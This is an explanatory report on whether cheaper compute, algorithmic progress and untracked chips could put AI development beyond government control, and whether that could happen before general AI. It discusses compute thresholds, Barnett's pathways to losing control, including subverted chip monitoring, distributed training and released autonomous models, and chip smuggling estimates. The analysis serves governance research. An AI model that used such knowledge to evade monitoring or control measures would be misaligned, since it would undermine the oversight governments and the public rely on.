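# Could Technology Make AI Regulation Ineffective, and Would That Happen Before or After General AI?

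## What it would mean for regulation to stop working

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through laws, export controls and agreements that limit how people build, obtain and use AI systems. The rules for the most powerful systems rely largely on the fact that building one takes thousands of specialised chips, running for weeks or months in data centres that a government can find. Some researchers argue that this is temporary. Cheaper chips, better methods, new kinds of hardware and AI itself could reduce the resources needed to build a dangerous system until no government could prevent anyone from obtaining one.

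Whether technology could make AI regulation ineffective, and whether that would happen before or after artificial general intelligence (AGI), depends on what counts as a rule having stopped working. People who argue about this often have different failures in mind. The timing also depends on what counts as AGI, which here means AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. Definitions differ, and forecasters who use a stricter one tend to give later dates for its arrival.

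### Training, weights and compute

Most of the systems in question are neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from large amounts of data. This learning stage, called training, produces a set of weights. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from a Washington think tank, describes weights as numbers that scale the signals passing between the network's artificial neurons. Running the trained model on new inputs is called inference, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can do it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

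Compute is the computing power that training and inference use, and by extension the chips that supply it. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) likens the total used in training to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, a chip's performance, measured in operations per second, is the car's speed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the class of Nvidia's H100, would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need about four months, and real runs take longer because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

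*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes tens of thousands of chips, while running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen. (Inference for millions of users adds up to more compute than training does, but no single user needs much of it.) A regulator who watches for large concentrations of chips will probably notice the training run but could easily miss one running copy of the model.

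### Rules on development, access and use

Rules on development can require a developer to report a large training run, test the resulting model or publish a safety plan. The strictest proposals would forbid the developer from training the model at all.

Access rules restrict who may obtain the chips or the finished model. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, and it updated the controls a year later. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the federal government also issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

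Rules on use govern what people do with a model rather than the model itself, through product standards, liability for harm, or bans on particular applications.

A change in technology can make one kind of rule ineffective without affecting another. A cap on large training runs stops working once developers no longer need large runs. But a court can still fine a bank for using a discriminatory lending model, however much computation the model took to train, because the court can find the bank and collect from its assets.

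Sastry and colleagues argue that regulating only the use of AI would not protect against the most severe harms, for two reasons. First, copies of a model run on little compute, so a regulator cannot reliably find them all, and the people who steal or misuse one may be criminals or hostile states whom legal penalties barely affect. Second, even a very limited deployment can cause great harm. One user who obtains the design of a new pathogen can pass it to everyone else, and a model that a company runs only internally could still cause harm outside. They conclude that governments need rules on development to back up rules on use. The debate about a point of no return is mostly about rules on development and the rules on chip access that support them.

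### Why governments chose compute

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms (the methods of training), compute and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it can be detected, withheld and measured, and because its supply chain is concentrated.

Large AI computing clusters are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, such as the one Amazon's cloud division announced, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The buildings that house such clusters can cover several football fields and need permits.

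Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and because two users cannot use the same capacity at once. But once a researcher has published an algorithm, anyone can copy it for free. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Inspectors can also count chips and check their specifications, whereas nobody has a good measure of talent. The supply of chips is concentrated in a few companies. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips when the paper appeared.

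In their comparison, compute rates high on all four properties. Algorithms rate low on detectability and excludability. The finished model rates low on detectability and quantifiability, so a government loses much of its control when training ends.

The same paper acknowledges that an operator could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that knowing where a data centre stands does not reveal what runs in it. Compute is also only a proxy for danger. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance on fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. More relevant here is their warning that as the compute behind a given capability shrinks, it becomes harder to detect and withhold, which means that two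 of the four properties hold only at large scale.

### The legal thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties, or a ban, apply. Three have mattered most so far.

| Rule | Threshold | What follows above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer notifies the government and shares safety-test results | Revoked January 2025 |
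| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | A presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities and so carries systemic risk, which brings extra duties | Law |
| California SB 53 (September 2025) | 10^26 operations | The developer publishes a transparency report; one with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework | Law |

None of these rules forbids a training run. Crossing the line creates duties to report, test or publish.

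The US order also covered hardware. Owners had to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, which at full speed would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. In Europe, the European Commission can also classify a model as carrying systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The AI Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes in the compute total the operations used to generate synthetic data and for fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model). California's SB 53, available in full in AGORA (2025), an archive of AI legislation, also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that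 share California's scope and definitions, and Illinois also requires an outside audit.

The US government has moved towards a different measure. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* summarises an order of 2 June 2026 under which three federal agencies are to define a "covered frontier model" using classified tests of what a model can do in cyberattack and defence. The order also includes a voluntary framework for companies. A capability test remains useful when training gets cheaper, but it requires a model to test, whereas a developer can estimate training compute before the run begins. This is a large disadvantage if the aim is to prevent a dangerous model from being created.

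### Out of date, too costly, or lost for good

The mildest failure is a rule that has gone out of date but that a legislature or agency can amend. Lawmakers expected this. Article 51 obliges the Commission to change its thresholds when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The California legislature also found that models from smaller companies behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need a further law. Pistillo and colleagues want a threshold to work as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a procedure for updating it. JOLT Digest (2026) raises a doubt about compute thresholds, suggesting that definitions in FLOPs may not last as new designs train more efficiently. That objection applies to only one measure, and the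 same article lists others, including benchmark scores, revenue and number of users.

A legislature can amend a rule to keep up with technology, but only up to a point. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations when the legislature sets its threshold there, and 10^23 some years later. The legislature can lower the threshold by a factor of 1,000. But the training run in the illustration above, which needed ten thousand chips for four months, would then need only ten chips for the same period. The rule would now cover university departments and small companies, and the regulator would have to know about many small clusters that nobody previously had to register. A determined state could perhaps still enforce the rule, but doing so would require more inspectors, intrude into private computing and lead people to give up harmless work. This is the second kind of failure, in which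 the rule remains enforceable but a government may refuse to accept what enforcement requires.

A loss is irreversible if no amount of spending and no agreement could repair it. The clearest example is the release of a model's weights, because once thousands of people have downloaded them, no later law can get the copies back.

The crossing point is the date when someone can train a dangerous capability on untracked compute, meaning chips whose location or use the regulator does not know. The point of no return is a change after which governments could not restrain AI development even if they agreed to. The crossing point may come before the point of no return, because a government that learned it had passed the crossing point for some capability might still find the chips and bring them back under supervision, if there were not too many.

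Repeal is different from technology making a rule ineffective. President Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day in office, and the follow-up order in the Federal Register (2025) directed officials to review everything agencies had done under it. The rule ended because government policy changed. The chips and companies stayed where they were, and a later president could issue the same order again.

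### Barnett's case that the option can be lost

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes the fullest argument that an irreversible point exists. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that favours a halt to the development of more advanced AI. The regulatory regime he uses as his standard reflects that background and is far stricter than any law now in force. But he asks the narrower question of whether governments could restrain AI later if they wanted to, which a reader who thinks a halt unwise can still ask.

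Barnett defines keeping the option as major governments still having "the capacity to impose sufficient restrictions" if they came to see further frontier development as an unacceptable risk. Under the restrictions he describes, states would ban training runs above a compute threshold and restrict research that would make the threshold useless, such as work on general-purpose capabilities. They would move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory to ensure that only those data centres receive them. They would also verify one another's compliance, since no state will hold back for long if it suspects that a rival is not doing the same. People would still be allowed to run existing models.

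He wants to prevent "catastrophically dangerous" models, meaning any system that could itself cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build one that could, or be modified into either kind. This class is broader than AGI. It includes a model that is excellent at AI research and mediocre at most other work, so by this definition governments could lose the option before anyone had built AGI.

He emphasizes training because restraint gets much harder afterwards. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors to train but only a few to run. A state also can't prove to its rivals that it has deleted a model, even if it has destroyed every copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, training itself spreads copies over many chips and saved checkpoints, and a developer who wanted to keep a copy could extract one more easily than an outside thief could.

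Barnett identifies fifteen pathways by which governments could lose the option, in four groups, and grades each by how readily anyone could undo it.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance failures | None | Existing chips become untrackable; new chip production becomes untrackable | Operators subvert the monitoring of chips |
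| Erosion of the training threshold | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling | Distributed training; research restrictions fail | None |
| Catastrophically dangerous models | Development; release; release of autonomous models | None | None |
| Political feasibility | None | Society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | AI companies' influence; states refuse verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

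Distributed training splits one training run across many sites, each of which may be small enough to escape the rules. Inference scaling lets a trained model work longer on a problem to get a better answer, which adds capability without adding training compute.

The five pathways in the first column all concern knowledge or software, which people can copy at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues contrasted compute with the other inputs on the same grounds. The pathways involving chips and politics are graded as more recoverable. Barnett grades losing track of existing hardware as difficult to reverse, but he says in his discussion that widespread proliferation "might be effectively irreversible".

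The pathways also make one another worse. Untracked chips weaken regulation more when distributed training works well, and better algorithms weaken it more when there are many untracked chips. If states refuse verification, research restrictions are likely to fail too.

The grades are Barnett's own judgements, and he attaches no probabilities or dates to them. They describe whether anyone could undo a development, not whether it would be enough to end governments' control. For example, nobody can unpublish a better training method, but researchers publish such methods all the time and the largest training runs still need large data centres. Algorithmic progress ends control only when it lets someone train a dangerous model on chips that regulators cannot see. The extreme case he gives is a single consumer graphics card. Even after a dangerous model has been trained, which he places among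 the nearly irreversible events, governments could still try to monitor the developer's inference and watch for stolen weights. He thinks this kind of containment may prove prohibitively difficult, but that does not quite show that control would be impossible.

Barnett's regime is also meant for governments that want high assurance. He accepts that it matters less for those satisfied with legal liability or with companies' reports on their own safety frameworks. SB 53 relies mostly on such reports. A government could pass his point of no return and still have disclosure laws that large companies obey. But he argues that slowing or steering AI development would require nearly the same monitoring as stopping it, so losing the ability to monitor would affect much more than the halt that MIRI wants.

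He claims that no reliable marker will show the point in advance. Nobody knows how much chip proliferation is too much, how to predict a model's abilities before training it, or how to measure whether a system could drive dangerous AI development by itself. Governments might recognize the threshold only after crossing it. He therefore recommends acting early, with location tracking on new chips, export controls that keep chip manufacture in few hands, mandatory reporting of capabilities, and talks between the United States and China.

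The lack of a marker supports Barnett's recommendation less than it first appears to. If nobody can measure the distance to the point, neither Barnett nor an opponent can show whether it is near or far off. His recommendation therefore depends on the claim that the early measures impose a fairly small burden, while the loss they guard against is permanent. He asserts that the burden is small without estimating it. Sastry and colleagues, who are sympathetic to governing compute, list threats to personal privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power among its risks, and a permanent system for locating every advanced chip would pose all three. Researchers also have some evidence about the distance, because they can estimate what a fixed capability costs to train from one year to the next, and roughly how many chips lie outside any government's view.

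## How falling training costs put a capability out of reach

The date of the crossing point depends on how fast the compute behind a capability falls and on how much compute lies outside a regulator's view. Suppose that training a dangerous capability takes C FLOP today. Algorithmic progress, the improvement of training methods, divides that requirement by some factor a every year, so after t years the capability takes C/a^t. Suppose also that someone can put U FLOP of untracked compute into one training run. The crossing comes when the requirement has fallen to U, and solving C/a^t = U for t gives

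t = ln(C/U) / ln(a)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose C is 10^27, ten times the threshold in California's law, and the untracked compute is a cluster of 16 H100s running for a year. At 40% of its rated speed, which is plausible in practice, the cluster supplies about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the requirement has to fall 5,000-fold. The table shows how many years this would take for four values of a taken from published estimates, and includes a smaller and a larger cluster for comparison.

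| Untracked cluster, running for a year | a = 3 | a = 6 | a = 16 | a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | 10.3 years | 6.3 years | 4.1 years | 2.8 years |
| 16 H100s | 7.8 years | 4.8 years | 3.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 1,600 H100s | 3.6 years | 2.2 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |

None of these figures is a forecast, because nobody has measured C for a catastrophic capability, and 16 chips is a deliberately small cluster, not an estimate of how many chips regulators have lost track of. In the table, an error about the rate can matter more than a large error about the number of chips. Losing track of 1,600 chips instead of 16 cuts the time before the crossing by a little over half, while moving from the lowest published rate to the highest cuts it by almost three quarters.

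The formula leaves out the falling price of chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite an estimate that the performance a dollar buys doubles about every two years. A constant budget therefore buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year, and ln(a) in the formula becomes ln(1.4a). In the 16-chip case, this shortens 7.8 years to 5.9, but 2.1 years only to 1.9. Other omissions make the formula's estimates too short. The cluster needs a year to complete its run, so the finished model arrives a year after the crossing. Its operators also need to know the best current methods. Pilz and colleagues point out that large training runs require talented researchers and that the biggest developers may keep some of their advances secret. If those methods take two years to leak out, the crossing comes two years later.

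### How researchers estimate the rate

The early measurements of a came from image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute it took to train a classifier as good as AlexNet, the leading one of 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less compute than in 2012, an improvement by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

For language models, the usual estimate is that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3 each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) derives this from 231 models from 2012 to 2023, each scored on how well it predicted a standard body of text. The paper starts from a known relationship in which a model's error shrinks as the number of its parameters (its weights), N, and the amount of its training data, D, grow.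 It then adds publication year, so that a later model behaves like an earlier one with more parameters and more data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so adding the yearly growth rates of "effective" N and D gives the growth rate of effective compute. In the paper's preferred version, the compute needed for a given error halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is a little under a factor of 3 per year.

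This figure covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out all later work to make the model more useful, such as teaching it to reason at length before answering. The method's lead author, Anson Ho, also criticised it in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. He notes that his model assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. He cites Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Newer data left the central estimate at 3 but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64. In the 16-chip example, that interval corresponds to a range of 2 to 21 years.

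*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measured capability more broadly. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and most become too easy within a few years, so no single benchmark covers a long period. The paper used 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal.

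To get from capability to algorithmic progress, they assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of a developer's methods and k for how much capability extra compute buys. They estimated k from families of models whose members differ in size. If b rises by an amount r each year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(r/k) each year. Their central result was a factor of 6, with a range of 2 to 50 across model families.

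Most of that width comes from k, because only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series, were suitable for estimating it. Since k is in the exponent, a modest error in it has a large effect on the result. If the true k were half the estimate, the result would be squared, so 6 would become 36.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, came out in the same month with a much higher figure. It uses a more direct method, applied to models from 2023 to 2025. Scher scored the models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. At each of several score levels, he picked out the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them to see how quickly the required compute fell. The median across levels was a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average, using weights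 he chose himself, was 57, which he rounds to 60. He doesn't fully believe either number, and his overall estimate is about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Ho and Denain's team had tried nearly the same approach in an appendix. They found a median of about 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 400, and considered the method unreliable. Scher's own lines vary even more, from about 2 times a year at one score level to about 30,000 at another. The 30,000 figure comes from a level that Grok 3 was the first model in his data to reach. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with, by the available estimates, far less compute. Grok 3's developer had used so much compute that any later model looks efficient by comparison, even though training methods had not improved tenfold in that week.

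A critic in the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that two compute-heavy models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, accounted for the whole result. Scher reran the analysis without them. The average fell from 57× to 44× per year and the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew the claim but still held that the method was too sensitive to trust. Both also forecast how far compute would fall in the year to September 2026, starting from the same DeepSeek model. Scher's central forecast implied a 20-fold fall and the critic's a 13-fold fall. By then they disagreed mainly about what the number meant. The critic thought it would overstate real progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models for benchmarks.

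The published figures differ partly because they measure different things. Scher separates catch-up, the speed at which others can reproduce an existing capability with less compute, from progress at the frontier, where better methods let developers reach a new capability. Catch-up is usually easier because followers know that the goal is achievable, may have read how the leader reached it, and can use the leader's model to produce their own training data. Training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one is called distillation. The newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, with about 3% of the compute that BERT took. Ho and Denain's team excluded distilled models from its main estimate where it could identify them. Scher included them, reasoning that followers will use whatever models exist.

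Scher's choice is better for the crossing point, because the owner of a hidden cluster is a follower and has no reason to avoid distillation. But his data are noisy, and his weighted average depends on a few strange lines. Ho's current best guess, in the Epoch AI newsletter, is a factor of about 10 a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. That seems a reasonable central value for reproducing a capability that already exists. In the 16-chip example it gives 3.7 years, with a range of 2.2 to 12.3 years across the interval.

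### Do the rates apply to capabilities nobody has trained?

These rates all describe capabilities that models already had. When no model has yet shown a capability, followers have no larger model to copy. Distillation can make an existing level of ability cheaper to reach, but Ho notes that it doesn't by itself produce a higher one.

Which value of a applies therefore depends partly on what governments do. If companies keep training larger models, one of them will probably reach the dangerous capability first, and catch-up rates apply from that day, provided that followers can access the model's outputs or learn how the company built it. Under the regime that Barnett describes, nobody would be allowed to train that first model, so followers would have nothing to copy and a would probably be nearer the bottom of the published range. In the 16-chip example, an a of 3 instead of 16 adds more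 than four and a half years. A rule that prevents anyone from training the first model therefore slows its own loss of effectiveness, unlike a rule that only requires the developer to report the model.

Evidence also suggests that a single value of a is the wrong way to describe progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and Besiroglu's team estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, an older kind of network, but combining the improvements in one model produced only a 7.9-fold gain. With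 other innovations from the literature included, they could explain a gain of less than 100 times at small scale.

Gundlach and colleagues found much of the rest by varying the scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced the LSTM after 2017, and its advantage grows with the size of the training run. At an easy error target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer, and at a harder target, 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the largest runs of 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. They conclude that algorithmic progress at small scale has been far slower than people assumed and has favoured developers with a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly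 distinguishes advances that depend on compute from those that do not, and estimates the transformer's benefit at 10 to 50 times at large scale.

If this is right, it weakens the crossing-point argument considerably. An invention that helps only in a run of 10^27 FLOP does nothing for someone who has 2 × 10^23. As the requirement falls towards what a small cluster can supply, the gains would shrink, so the last part of the fall would take longest. Ho calculates from the paper's results that efficiency improved about 2.2 times a year at 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, the requirement would take more than ten years to come within reach of the 16-chip cluster.

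The finding is limited in two ways. First, "small" in these experiments means transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and training runs of at most about 10^18 FLOP. The hidden cluster in the example has some 200,000 times that much compute, so it falls in the range where the transformer's advantage was already large. The figures for 10^23 FLOP are themselves an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude, which Ho calls heroic. Second, the study hardly deals with data. Ho thinks much recent progress came from better training data, including text that other models wrote, and he points out that capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little. Nobody has shown that gains from better data disappear at small scale.

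However, training costs may fall faster for capabilities that are harder to reach. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu found that Hernandez and Brown's rate could vary about tenfold depending on whether the chosen level of performance is easy or hard to reach. Progress towards an easy target looks slow because early methods could also reach it with somewhat more compute. Dangerous capabilities are likely to be hard targets, which only the largest training runs of their day can reach, so their cost could fall faster after the first success than an average over all levels suggests.

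Some of the measured savings in training may also come from inference scaling, which moves part of the cost to running the model. Scher thinks this matters little for catastrophic misuse, since the absolute cost of a task is usually small. He cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattack exploits for about $24 each. The critic replied that present models can't do anything catastrophic, and that the running cost does matter for tasks at the edge of their ability. A long research project on a hidden cluster might be such a task, because the cluster limits how many copies of the model its owner can run.

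It's also uncertain whether a stays constant. In their review of other fields, Ho and Besiroglu's team report that commercial software for linear programming, a standard optimisation problem, became more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995. They also cite a study of over 100 families of algorithms, many of which had stagnated while others had improved enormously. A 5,000-fold fall has some precedent in language models if the 22,000-fold estimate is even roughly right, but using the formula means assuming that another will follow at the same speed. Progress could slow as researchers exhaust the easier ideas, or speed up if AI systems take over part of the research.

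### When a lead protects the public

Better methods help the leading developers as well as their followers, and Pilz and colleagues build their analysis on this point. Greater efficiency has an access effect, because more people can afford to train a model of a given performance, and a performance effect, because a given budget buys a better model. The paper describes three groups: companies that spend heavily to advance the frontier, organisations with substantial but smaller budgets, and individuals or academic groups with little compute. The first group reaches a new capability, the second gets there some time later and the third last. By then the first group has moved on to newer capabilities. If budgets stay constant, efficiency spreads each capability without closing the gap between the groups. In practice, the largest developers have increased their spending faster than everyone else.

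Suppose a leader always trains with 10^27 FLOP and a hidden developer always with 2 × 10^23. The leader has 5,000 times as much compute however good the methods become, but by the same formula the hidden developer's lag, t, is 7.8 years if a is 3 and 2.1 years if a is 60. Faster progress therefore gives the public less time between the day a company discovers a dangerous capability and the day anyone with a small cluster can reproduce it.

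Whether that advantage protects anyone depends on the kind of harm. In some contests, only the gap between the two sides matters. Pilz and colleagues cite financial trading, where a tiny advantage in speed decides who profits. Cybersecurity is partly like this. A large developer could offer tools that detect and respond to attacks from weaker models, and it could run many more copies of its models than the attacker could. If defenders use their better models to find flaws first, and the owners of vulnerable systems install the repairs, a model trained on a hidden cluster and several years behind the frontier may do little damage, even though it would have been alarming when its capabilities were new.

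Other harms depend on what the weaker model can do, regardless of how capable the stronger one is. In the paper's example, even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. The attacker needs to succeed only once, while the defender has to develop a treatment and get it to people. The harm therefore depends on whether the follower has crossed an absolute level of danger, and the access effect guarantees that it eventually will if the trend continues. A model that its developer can't control is a similar case. Pilz and colleagues point out that careful companies might decline to deploy such a model, but that falling costs would still let more and more people create one.

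The lead can also shrink. On some tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits, performance reaches a ceiling beyond which more compute brings no practical benefit. If a dangerous task has such a ceiling, the leader stops improving there and followers catch up. The leader could then still rely on running more copies of its model, but not on having a better one. The lead is smaller from the start when the follower is a state with large resources. It also shrinks if leading developers put safety ahead of new capabilities, which is responsible but weakens this defence.

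Pilz and colleagues therefore treat the performance effect as a way to gain time. They propose that governments use the period between a capability's discovery and its proliferation to learn from leading developers what is coming, commission defensive tools, and restrict other things an attacker needs, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They accept that this may fail, and that governments may have to limit development in advance if a capability strongly favours attackers or if models of a given performance are inherently uncontrollable. They also argue that monitoring the largest clusters remains useful however cheap older capabilities become, because the most capable models will still come from those clusters. Regulators can therefore still use a compute threshold to get the first warning of which capabilities are about to spread, even if it can no longer stop them from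 spreading.

Whether there is enough time depends on the defence. Screening DNA orders uses existing technology, but building usage limits into chips takes longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives 18 months to 4 years for research and development, and about 4 more years for the new chips to spread widely enough. The total of 5.5 to 8 years is longer than the 16-chip example allows if progress is faster than about 5 times a year.

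### Would limits on compute slow the progress itself?

Researchers need compute to invent better methods as well as to use them, so a cap on compute might reduce *a* and therefore lose its effect more slowly. Barnett (2025) tested this against the historical record in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pre-training improvements that the developers of two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had adopted. For each, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. He then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under caps of different sizes.

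A cap at the total compute used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 methods, and so would a rule that nobody may use more than eight H100 chips. Nine of the 36 took almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and needed no full training run to confirm that they worked. Some of those nine still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method of spreading a model's training over many chips, took a negligible number of operations, but its inventors tested it on hardware with the speed of about 50 H100s, so only the limit on chips would have blocked it.

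Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He adds that American export controls on chips probably won't slow it much in rival states either, since those states already have enough hardware for algorithmic research.

The count gives all 36 improvements equal weight, although their gains differed in size. If the blocked half had carried half of the total gain, measured logarithmically, the cap would have replaced a with its square root and doubled every time in the table above. A rate of 3 would have become 1.7, and the 16-chip cluster would have needed 15.5 years. But Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to very few inventions. The largest by far, the transformer, took little compute to discover. Its original experiments ran on a single machine with eight older chips, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100,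 so a limit of eight H100s would not have prevented the discovery.

Barnett, however, counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each method. That leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing on larger models, which is needed to know whether a method works at scale. Ho quotes a researcher who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as saying that many ideas that look good at small scale don't work at large scale. A cap would make these failures harder to find, which would hurt anyone trying to advance the frontier. It would hurt the owner of a hidden cluster less, because a method that only has to work at 2 × 10^23 FLOP doesn't need to be tested beyond that size.

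The requirements are also rising. Among improvements that took a measurable amount of computation, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware about 2.1-fold. If this continued to 2028, the typical new method would take about 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s to develop, so caps at those levels might slow research more than they would have in the past. But the trend may partly reflect researchers using more compute simply because they had it. Barnett expects that under a cap they would run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas sooner and turn towards methods that suit systems with little compute. This last response would be the worst for a regulator, since a small hidden cluster can use those methods. He suggests combining caps with legal restrictions, and acknowledges that slowing the research would delay AI's benefits as well as its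 risks.

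## Where the chips are and whether they can be tracked

How soon the crossing comes also depends on U, the untracked compute that someone can put into a single training run. A government can estimate U only if it knows roughly how many AI chips exist and who has them. New chips pass through very few companies before reaching their first buyer but possibly many more afterward, so they are easiest to count early in the supply chain.

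### From lithography machines to data centres

Advanced chips are made with ASML's lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. Export restrictions already limit where the company can sell them. The machines are few and large, and a government that knows where each one is can estimate how many advanced chips a country could make, but not how many it actually makes.

A regulator could count chips more accurately at the plants that make them, since every chip has to leave one. Ansari reports that in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation. TSMC's only real competitors in making the most advanced chips were Samsung and Intel. The plants, or specialised packaging companies, then mount each processor beside stacks of very fast memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Kryś,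 Sharma and Egan (2025) note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that this memory often makes up nearly half the cost of the best chips. A regulator with the memory makers' delivery records could check the plants' figures against them.

Nvidia sells most of the finished chips, with more than 80% of the market for AI processors according to MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's market note. Nvidia knows its direct customers, but many of them are server makers and distributors who sell the chips on. To track the resold chips, governments rely largely on customs declarations, which can differ widely between countries. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion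 of smuggled chips.

Chips become easier to count again when they are in a data centre run by a cloud company. Cloud companies bill by use, so they already record which chips each customer rents and for how many hours. Those records don't cover chips that a company runs in its own building. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their graphics processor imports and power use. That would cover both rented chips and those that companies run for themselves.

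### Who holds the chips

Public counts of AI chips come from company accounts and analysts' estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of them were running. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that 15 million would draw more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses.

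Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of this compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The figure is an imperfect guide to how much compute is in large data centres, because these companies also run smaller sites and others, such as xAI, own very large ones. But a regulator could account for most of the world's AI chips by dealing with these five American companies. The other 29% comes to almost 6 million H100-equivalents.

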